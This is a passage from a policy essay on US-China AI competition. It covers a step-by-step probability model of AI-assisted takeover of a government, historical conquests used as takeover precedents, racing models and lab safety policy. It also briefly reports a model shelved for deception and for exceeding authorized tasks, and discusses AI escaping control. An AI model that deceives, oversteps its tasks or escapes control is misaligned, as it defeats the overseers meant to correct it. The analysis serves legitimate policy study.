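| Enter government networks and stay hidden | 70% | 95% |
| Gain influence over enough officials and officers | 40% | 70% |
| Help an allied faction take power | 40% | 70% |
| Keep that faction in power and loyal | 50% | 75% |
| Carry out a successful armed attack | 50% | 70% |
| **All five steps** | **2.8%** | **24%** |

Each step is less than twice as likely to succeed against the weak defender as against the strong one, but the whole plan is almost nine times as likely to succeed. AI that helped a little at every step could therefore matter more than one powerful new weapon. If the attacker only wanted control of the government, it could stop after four steps, with a 5.6% chance of success against the strong defender and a 35% chance against the weak one. The second figure is close to the American success rate in the Cold War, so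 AI would not have to do anything extraordinary for an attacker to reach it.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step can make a plan look less likely to succeed than it is, because an attacker can skip a step or find a way around it. For example, if an allied party wins a fair election, the attacker doesn't need to blackmail anyone. The attacker can also try several countries. With a 5.6% chance of taking over each of ten strong defenders, it would have a 44% chance of taking over at least one. That figure assumes the attempts are independent, but exposing one would put the other governments on their guard.

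### The Spanish conquests as a precedent

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that a small force with a modest lead in technology and experience can win control of a much larger society by exploiting its divisions. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532.

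These conquests look more like the takeover scenario than like an ordinary war. Both commanders took the ruler hostage and gave orders through him for a while. They also found local people who wanted the ruling power gone, so they did not have to defeat the empire's whole army with their own men.

Their allies did much of the fighting, though. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside Cortés, for reasons of their own. Smallpox killed a large part of the population, including the Aztec ruler who succeeded Moctezuma. The Incas had just been through a civil war. Taking Moctezuma hostage did not give Cortés lasting control. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of the capital and killed hundreds of his men, and he needed a huge allied army to return. Pizarro's chosen emperor, Manco Inca, rebelled in 1536, and the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

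People also remember the expeditions that succeeded more than the ones that failed. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528 with similar weapons, and only four are known to have survived.

Kokotajlo's third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, addresses the objection about disease. In the early sixteenth century, Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean from people who had guns and had long been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans. But he did not conquer the large states inland. The three cases are good evidence that a small advantage can gain an attacker a lot in a divided country. They are weaker evidence about a country that is united, has allies and knows what its rival can do. The Aztecs lacked that knowledge because they had never heard of Spain, but every government today has heard of AI.

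### What defenders can do

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a small group that included Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers learned of them, as Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* explains. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a ministry in another country also benefits once it installs the update. But a published fix also helps attackers locate the flaw, and AI can help them do so faster. Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos became widely available, organizations would have to install fixes much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

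A country can keep its most important systems off the internet. It can count paper ballots by hand, keep military orders on a separate network, and require several people to approve a large payment or troop movement. An attacker then has to corrupt people, which is slower and riskier than breaking into computers. Disconnected systems are harder to use and update, so no government can isolate everything.

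Fearon points out that hacking also makes complicated operations less predictable for everyone. A state that has broken into its neighbor's networks cannot be sure that the neighbor has not done the same, or that the files it is reading are real. If the defender finds the intruder and says nothing, it can feed the attacker false plans for months. These would be especially hard to detect for an attacker whose AI sometimes makes up findings.

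Many of these defenses are cheap, and a small country could adopt them without advanced AI. Finding flaws in its own software before a stronger state does is harder, because it probably cannot build a model as good as the attacker's. It would have to get one from an ally or a foreign company, and give that supplier some of the access it is trying to deny to others.

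## What models and experiments show about racing and safety

In a two-by-two game, a state either races or holds back. Real developers also choose how carefully to race, including how long to test an AI model, when to wait, and how much computing power to use for safety. Economists and political scientists have modeled this choice, some for states and some for companies. In one recent experiment, people played a similar race for money.

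### Two teams that know each other's ability

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. In the model, teams, which could be companies or states, race to build powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus s, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds powerful AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

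A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. The team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can do one of two things. It can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) on average, because the leader's AI works with probability s. Or it can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, overtake the leader, and get about s − Δ. Overtaking is better if

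s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e without being overtaken. If it went any higher, the rival would overtake it, and the leader would have to cut its safety in response. Going lower would add risk for no benefit, since the leader is already winning. So when Δ is less than e, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, and the risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/e. When Δ is at least e, the leader can choose complete safety.

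For example, if the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the risk is 40%. The second team would have to cut its safety to 0.3 to catch up, and its expected payoff would then be 0.3, the same as if it lost (half of 0.6). If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.5, for a payoff of almost 0.5 rather than the 0.4 it would get by losing. If enmity is 1, any safety level above 0.3 would give the second team a reason to overtake the leader, so the leader chooses 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%, even though the technology and the teams' abilities are the same.

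The model supports one claim made by defenders of racing, that a longer lead allows more care. At an enmity of 1, doubling the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the risk from 70% to 40%. But the leader in the model uses its whole lead for safety because, unlike a real government, it knows exactly how far ahead it is and gains nothing from winning by a wide margin. The model also leaves out the option of not building the AI at all.

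### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means ability matters much more than cutting corners.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because it narrows the average gap in ability between the best two, from a third of μ with two teams to a sixth with five. If enmity and μ are both 1 and everyone knows everyone's ability, the average risk rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

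More teams can lower the risk, however, when each team knows only its own ability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as teams are added. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the average risk from 3% to 1.3%. At low values of μ, extra teams still raise the risk.

The result on information is more surprising. The table gives the average risk for two teams, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

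| Enmity and μ | Teams know nobody's ability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's ability. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and so does a team that knows its rival is close. A team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for all these situations. Compared with knowing only their own ability, knowing each other's as well lowers the risk in the first row and raises it in the last, so the effect depends on the other numbers.

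Governments cannot choose to be ignorant of their own ability, so the comparison between the last two columns matters more for policy. Its result depends on the unrealistic assumption that the team with the highest score always wins.

### Luck and waiting in races between states

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply the model to two states and add luck. The first state wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))), where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.3 higher than its rival's has a 65% chance of winning if m is 2 and a 95% chance if m is 10. In the limit as m grows, the state with the higher score always wins, and the leader's safety is again Δ/e.

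Luck generally makes the race safer, because cutting corners then improves a state's chances less. It also affects whether letting states see each other's ability raises or lowers the risk. With an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, this openness lowers the risk when m is below about 6 and raises it when m is higher. Even at the far extreme, with no luck, the harm from openness can be tiny. For that case, with the same enmity and μ, the original formulas give an average risk of about 49% either way.

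It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as researchers learn what a technology requires. When estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb still ranged from one pound to 44 tons, physicists published important results on fission. They became secretive as the prospect of a working bomb grew clearer. If AI progress has also become more predictable, small leads may matter more, and states may have more reason to cut corners on safety.

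In the races modelled so far, only the winner could cause a disaster. In reality, both states test powerful systems during the race, and either could have an accident. This makes the race more dangerous, because each state knows that its rival's carelessness could undo its own safety efforts. In the simplest case, where neither state knows its ability and enmity is 1, a state whose choices account for half of overall safety takes half as much care as one whose choices account for all of it. A state that is less concerned about disasters also adds to the danger, because it cuts more corners and its rival responds by doing the same.

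Cold War examples suggest that information about a rival's capabilities can either slow a race or start one. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed the claims and thought the United States was far behind, so the Americans built missiles quickly. By 1961 they had 40 and the Soviets had four. If the Americans had known the true number, they might have hurried less. But the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957, which showed everyone what the Soviet Union could do, started a space race between two close rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases make the mechanism plausible but don't test it. The missile case is also about how many weapons a state built, not how carefully it built them.

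*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also models two states, but in each period a state can either deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. A state that deploys can choose a more powerful version, which raises both its chance of winning and the risk of a disaster that harms both states. The state that is behind may catch up while they wait.

In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a close race can be more or less dangerous than an uneven one. If hostility is moderate, or the lagging state is weak, the lagging state will not use a risky version of the technology unless it catches up, so catching up increases the danger. But if hostility is high and the lagging state is fairly capable, it uses a risky version while still behind, and the danger falls when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace. A runner far behind gives up, and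 two runners side by side can each win honestly, but a runner who is slightly behind may see a shortcut as the only chance. So widening the American lead over China might make China more careful or more reckless, depending on how hostile the two were and whether China still thought it could win.

Safety research can also increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a state can deploy a modest system with a 2% risk of disaster or a powerful one with a 20% risk, and chooses the modest one. If researchers cut the powerful system's risk to 8%, the state may switch to it, raising the actual risk from 2% to 8%. The research would have reduced the actual risk only if it had brought the powerful system's risk below 2%.

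This is less of a problem between bitter enemies, because they may already be using the most dangerous systems, and making those safer reduces the risk. That supports the proposal by Rendall and colleagues that states should share their safety research. Sharing is most likely to work as intended when relations are bad, although governments are least willing to share then.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a broader exchange, in which the leading state shares other technical knowledge and the lagging state gives up one kind of technology in return. When the rewards for winning are high, this exchange prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too wide nor too narrow.

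### When rivals can respond to each other's speed

In the original model, neither side can reward the other for slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change their speed at any time in response to each other. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, and a firm can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1, where 1 is faster than g. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. Each firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

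Whether the firms race depends on how the risk of disaster, expressed as a rate, compares with the growth they give up by keeping pace with safety. If both slow from full speed to g, their profits grow more slowly by (1 − g)(α − β). When the risk is lower than this, they race, because slowing down would hurt their profits more than the danger does. A leader whose rival will race regardless gives up more growth by slowing down, (1 − g)α, because it also loses its lead. When the risk is higher than (1 − g)α, even this leader does better to hold back for a while, so permanent racing by both firms is no longer stable.

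Between the two cutoffs, the firms may race or keep a safe pace, and either outcome is stable if both firms expect it. For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If g, the rate at which safety knowledge advances, rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so restraint becomes possible at a much lower level of danger.

The upper cutoff distinguishes this model from the LessWrong model, in which a state should always join a committed racer. In this model, a leader can keep everyone safe for a time by pausing, because no dangerous AI exists until its rival overtakes it, but a firm that is already behind cannot do this.

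Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a new system, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. When the risk is between the cutoffs and never rises above the upper one, restraint lasts only if the delay before the rival reacts is short enough. With a constant risk, the same values and a discount rate of 3, the longest delay that allows restraint is about seven times as long at a risk of 0.9 as at 0.6. Rivals who see only a moderate danger would therefore have to watch each other much more closely.

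This result differs from Armstrong and colleagues' because rivals in their model choose only once, so learning that the other is close gives each a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can respond to each other over time, and the same knowledge lets them catch a cheat. This is probably more realistic, because companies and governments watch and respond to each other over the years. But Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know exactly how far safety knowledge has advanced. Nobody knows this about AI, and rivals who disagreed about it could each think the other was cheating.

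### Companies competing for a prize

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose on average from building AGI. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

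More resources always make AGI arrive sooner, but their effect on risk changes at the same critical number of firms. Below that number, giving each firm more resources can make AI safer, because firms can put them into both speed and safety, but above it, more resources make AI more dangerous. The model is about companies, but it gives a reason to doubt that cutting off a rival's supply of chips would always make the rival more careful.

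*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long three labs would take to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and how likely a catastrophe would be. It estimates that racing labs would take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing power each lab uses to make AI more capable would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1%.

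Extra time is valuable in this model because safety knowledge grows every month. If labs learned nothing about safety while they waited, a delay could increase the danger, since people would spend longer living with AI that was already dangerous. The benefit of going slowly therefore depends on how researchers use the time and whether safety work done with today's models also helps with later ones.

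Gan gives two reasons why the labs go too fast. Each wants to win the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the competition for the prize before addressing the shared danger closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Averaging this with the result of removing it second gives 65%. When the starting chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the two figures are 69% and 44%.

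These percentages are not estimates of how real labs behave. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that the model's labs would choose the research spending the scenario requires, so it is unsurprising that competition explains much of their speed. The model is more useful for comparing policies within the scenario.

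Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. If a lab cut research's share of its computing power from 50% to 25%, it would finish only about four months later, because its total computing power would keep growing. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that requires safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

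The two models of company competition differ somewhat on what one cautious company can achieve. In the first, a firm that convincingly commits to going slowly leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Gan finds that competitors slow down only partly and, under different assumptions about the prize, may not slow down at all. Either way, competitors have to believe the commitment, and a lab that later saw a rival catching up would be tempted to break it.

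Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their findings at once, because no lab could get ahead. Revealing only how capable a lab is would leave the lead in place. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late and leave things out, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals. A government that wanted to stay ahead of China would therefore probably oppose a policy of publishing findings, even though it would end the race among the country's own companies in Gan's model.

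### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analyzed the choices of 338. About 44% were from South Africa and 11% from Poland. Each person played a company, not a state, and raced against one other person.

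In every round, each player chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on there was a 20% chance after each round that it would end. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

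A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the version of the game, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that chance. Players who tied faced the same risk as winners, but losers could not suffer a setback.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, choosing Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions. Their general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, did not predict how they played. In the 10% version, added later, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

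The finding in the paper's title came from an after-the-fact analysis of the data. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). But players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again if they were ahead.

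The rival's last move was a better predictor. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose it too were about 80% higher in the same analysis. But in the type of analysis the researchers had planned beforehand, this effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. Players may well have been copying their rivals, but the evidence is not strong.

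The rules of the game also explain some of the behavior. Unsafe earned 1.4 points more than Safe in every round, whatever the rival did, and only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. A player who expected to lose therefore had no reason to choose Safe. Even a slight fear of falling behind could have been enough to make people choose Unsafe, because a single Unsafe choice could decide the winner. If both players chose Safe for nine rounds, each would end with 59 points. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win the whole prize and average 99 points, even in the version where the chance of a setback could reach 90%, because one Unsafe choice would raise it to only 10%.

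The players also did not face the main danger in an AI race, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. In the models, an accident hurts both sides, so each has a reason to want the other to be careful. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition makes people less careful than they would be alone. It is some evidence that people respond to what a rival does, but weak evidence about how a government would act with millions of lives at stake.

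### What survives a change of assumptions

In all of these models, racers have a reason to take less care than would be best for them jointly, because each gains from being first while its rivals bear part of the danger. This is true even when no one is reckless or misinformed, and it applies to both states and firms, in single choices and in long contests. A long enough lead or a great enough danger can still make restraint worthwhile.

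In the three models that measure hostility directly, two of them about states, greater hostility never makes the race safer. Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't measure hostility, but it includes how much a rival's progress harms a firm. When firms can see each other's progress and the risk is constant, greater harm makes restraint easier to sustain, because both firms have more to gain from stopping the race. So fear of each other's AI might lead two states to cut corners, or to agree to slow down if each could see what the other was doing.

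The effect of a larger lead is less certain. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead always makes the leader safer, but the leader's rival never deploys anything. Stafford and colleagues allow a lagging state to gamble, and in their model a larger lead can make the race more dangerous. The advice to stay far ahead for safety therefore depends on what the state in second place would do, and none of these models can show what China would do in that position.

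More competitors usually mean more danger, so merging projects might help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include mergers among the policies that can improve matters in some circumstances. But their model leaves out the danger that whoever ran the single remaining project would have too much power at home.

Most of the recent models that distinguish racing from a coordinated slowdown are about companies. Their main remedy is a common rule, which a government can impose on its own labs but not on a foreign rival's. Gan's figure of 69 months is based on the assumption that every lab in the race obeys the rule. If American labs followed it and Chinese labs did not, the American labs would be like one cautious company whose competitors slow down only partly or not at all.

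## What competition between the United States and China has done to safety

In models of racing, rivals take less care than would be best for both. It is hard to tell whether competition has had this effect on the United States and China, because a government may be careless about AI for other reasons. Companies in the same country compete for customers, many politicians dislike regulation whatever China does, and some officials doubt that AI is very dangerous. An official who cancels a safety rule for one of these reasons may still cite competition with China because it is a persuasive argument.

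If rivalry is the real reason a government relaxes its AI rules, we would expect it to relax those on leading models and military AI more than those on, say, hiring software, which hardly affects the balance of power. We would also expect the government to give up money to stay ahead, for instance by refusing to sell advanced chips, and to be more willing to slow down when it thinks it has a long lead.

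The United States fits this description only partly. Rendall and colleagues take its government's approval of Nvidia H200 chip sales to China as a sign that it has not raced consistently. Trump has also refused to slow down while claiming a large lead, which suggests a dislike of regulation at least as much as a fear of losing.

Experts consider competition one of the most serious risks from AI, but their estimates do not separate competition between states from competition between companies. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in three anonymous rounds, between which they could read each other's reasons and change their answers. The experts rated the severity of "competitive dynamics", a race among developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, at 3.49 out of 5, level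 with the highest score. On average, they saw a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6). A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and the second threshold is much easier to reach. The experts thought five risks would still have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took practical precautions. Competition was not one of the five, so they apparently thought its effects could be reduced.

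### Early nuclear programs

The first nuclear programs are a useful comparison because no companies were racing to sell the product. Soviet leaders wanted a bomb quickly because the United States already had one. In January 1949, corrosion forced engineers to shut down the reactor near Chelyabinsk that made their plutonium. The managers had little other uranium, so instead of discarding the fuel, they had workers pull out tens of thousands of radioactive slugs by hand and reload the sound ones. Many of the workers received large doses of radiation. The plant also poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, where villagers downstream got their drinking water.

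The United States cut a safety margin too. Operators at the Hanford plant in Washington State normally let used reactor fuel cool for about 90 days before dissolving it, so that its radioactive iodine could decay. Half of this iodine decays every eight days, so about one part in 2,400 is left after 90 days. In December 1949, three months after learning of the first Soviet bomb test, the operators dissolved a batch after only 16 days, when a quarter of the iodine was left. The military wanted to practice detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. The experiment, known as the Green Run, spread about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine over nearby farms and towns, and the government kept it secret until 1986.

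The operators of the Green Run knew how long the fuel should cool, so ignorance does not explain what they did. Rivalry alone can therefore lead even a democracy to endanger its own citizens. But the harm fell on workers and people living nearby, not on the leaders who approved the programs. Losing control of a superintelligence would hurt the leaders too, so they have more reason to be careful if they believe it could happen.

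### China as an argument against regulation

American officials and companies have often cited China when arguing against AI rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind this argument, that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI said the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. In May, the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

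The White House was more receptive to the argument. *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025) compares AI to the space race. It tells federal agencies to revise or repeal rules that hinder AI, and to limit AI funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective, though it accepts "prudent" state laws.

The same plan supports some safety research. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and it proposes programs to understand, control and test AI systems. One reason it gives is that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defense. The administration thus used national security to argue for safety research as well as against regulation.

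Other motives explain much of the deregulation at least as well as rivalry with China does. On his first day in office, Trump cancelled an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The 2024 Republican platform had promised this on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and that passage did not mention China. In 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Weaker rules on discrimination would do very little to keep the United States ahead of China.

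Cost-cutting also played a part. Rendall and colleagues note that in early 2025 the administration set out to dismiss all federal employees still on probation, including most of those who worked on AI. A government that cared only about beating China would have tried to keep them.

Abiri argues that a country loses more than it gains by giving up safety rules, even if it cares only about security. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so any lead gained from weaker rules may soon disappear. Abiri also cites research on environmental regulation, which usually finds that rules have small effects on competitiveness and sometimes that they encourage innovation.

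The evidence on shrinking leads is less reassuring now that American labs keep some of their best models to themselves. The comparison with environmental rules is also limited, because carmakers had years to adapt to a new pollution standard, while a three-month delay might matter a great deal between labs that are only months apart. Some rules would cause such a delay, such as a compulsory wait before training the next model, but a lab can publish a safety plan without stopping its research.

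### The military's order to move faster

The evidence that rivalry reduced care is stronger for the American armed forces. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

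Hegseth did not define alignment, a word that officials also use for agreement between offices, but his orders clearly prioritize speed. He wants the armed forces to have the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The board might be able to waive parts of the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which is a policy and not a law. He also told officials to measure AI's deployment speed, use and effect on missions, but did not ask them to measure accidents.

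Rivalry is a good explanation here, because the strategy concerns military systems and Hegseth gives the race as his reason for accepting more risk. He names no country, but China is the only rival close to the United States in AI. The action plan of July 2025 had said that military AI should be secure and reliable, so the emphasis changed within six months. But an order to move faster does not prove that anyone has skipped an important test. The US military has been slow to adopt even cheap drones, and many of its officers may keep working at their usual pace.

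Hegseth also ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to contracts for AI services within 180 days, which would stop suppliers from forbidding lawful uses. Anthropic refused to lower its safeguards on autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon named the company a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Trump and Hegseth gave government agencies six months to stop using Anthropic's products. A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits over the dispute were still open that spring.

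Rivalry does not explain this dispute as well as it explains the rest of the strategy. A military that wanted the best AI as soon as possible had good reason to accept Anthropic's terms, because refusing them meant losing some of the best models. Ideology probably played a part, since the order on lawful use appears under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism", in a passage that also rejects models with ideological "tuning". The government could also argue that a private company should not decide what soldiers may do, an objection that many people would share and that has little to do with rivalry or ideology. Whatever its motives, the Pentagon has shown other labs that keeping a safeguard can cost them money.

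### A partial return to federal oversight

The same administration became more cautious about some dangers in 2026, largely because Anthropic's Mythos Preview was so good at hacking. By May, all five leading American labs had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. Tom's Hardware reported that the center had completed more than 40 assessments. The center mainly looks for abilities that would help people hack computers or make biological or chemical weapons.

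The White House also drafted an executive order that would reportedly have required a 90-day government review before a leading model could be released. Trump abandoned it in May after industry leaders objected, according to Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review*. Under the order he signed on June 2, companies are only invited to give the government access, for up to 30 days. Models qualify based on a classified test of their hacking ability, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

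The administration finished the details of its framework for testing AI models in August. It planned to exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). In September it had still not published the framework, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

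Pressure from companies seems to explain the retreat from 90 compulsory days to 30 voluntary ones better than fear of China does, though the companies may have used China as an argument. The White House explained its decision in a social media post, quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, by saying that overseeing AI models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

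Fear of China would have been a weak reason to reject the longer review. A review before release delays sales, but the lab can still use the model for its own research while it waits. Chinese labs would also have to wait longer to train their own models on its answers. American businesses and the armed forces would get new models later, which is a real disadvantage, but the delay would have hurt the AI companies more than the country.

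The exemption for open models may have more to do with China. The administration's 2025 plan says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. The best open models are now Chinese, and the administration may not have wanted to make American companies wait while their Chinese competitors released new versions. It may also have considered cheaper models less dangerous.

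Rivalry probably helped bring about the framework by giving the government a reason to worry about hacking and weapons, since a hostile state could use a model like Mythos Preview to attack American networks. But the framework's test of hacking ability does not measure whether a lab can control its own AI.

State governments have gone further than Washington. Since January 2026 California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster. Trump has tried to stop such laws. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state rules on AI, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a single national standard, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). So far, warnings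 about China have done more to prevent federal rules than state ones. But the state laws mostly require companies to report what they are doing and let them decide how much risk to take.

### How American labs respond to rivals

Some labs' safety policies take competition into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need, allows the company to relax them if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision, and judge that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause.

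These clauses are based on the idea that once a dangerous system is available, a second one adds little danger. That makes sense for a model that helps people build weapons, because a terrorist needs only one, but much less sense for loss of control, because each additional system is another chance of disaster. If five labs each ran a system with a 2% chance of escaping control, and the risks were independent, there would be nearly a 10% chance that at least one escaped. A lab that relaxed its safeguards could also give the next lab a reason to do the same.

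These clauses apply wherever the competitor is based. A Chinese lab or another American company could trigger one by releasing an open model, since users can often remove such a model's safeguards. In The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that Silicon Valley often blames China for its own speed, while its companies seem to feel the most pressure from each other. This is plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic would still be competing for the same customers if China stopped developing AI tomorrow.

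Labs have sometimes delayed or limited releases despite this pressure. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Its problems reportedly included deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Anthropic gave up sales when it limited Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April.

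Both decisions show that labs do not always give in to competition, but they don't show what a lab would do if it thought one delay could lose it the whole contest. OpenAI had released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, so its customers did not wait long. A lab that holds back a release can also still use the model internally, where it could help build the next one.

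### Is China racing toward superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, broadly agree. They note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and that groups with inside knowledge and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before. They also see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology in the AI competition than in the nuclear arms race.

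China's main AI program, the "AI Plus" initiative, is consistent with this view. According to Cowhig's *2026* (2026), it aims to spread AI through six areas: science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Superintelligence is not among them, though the program includes automated research.

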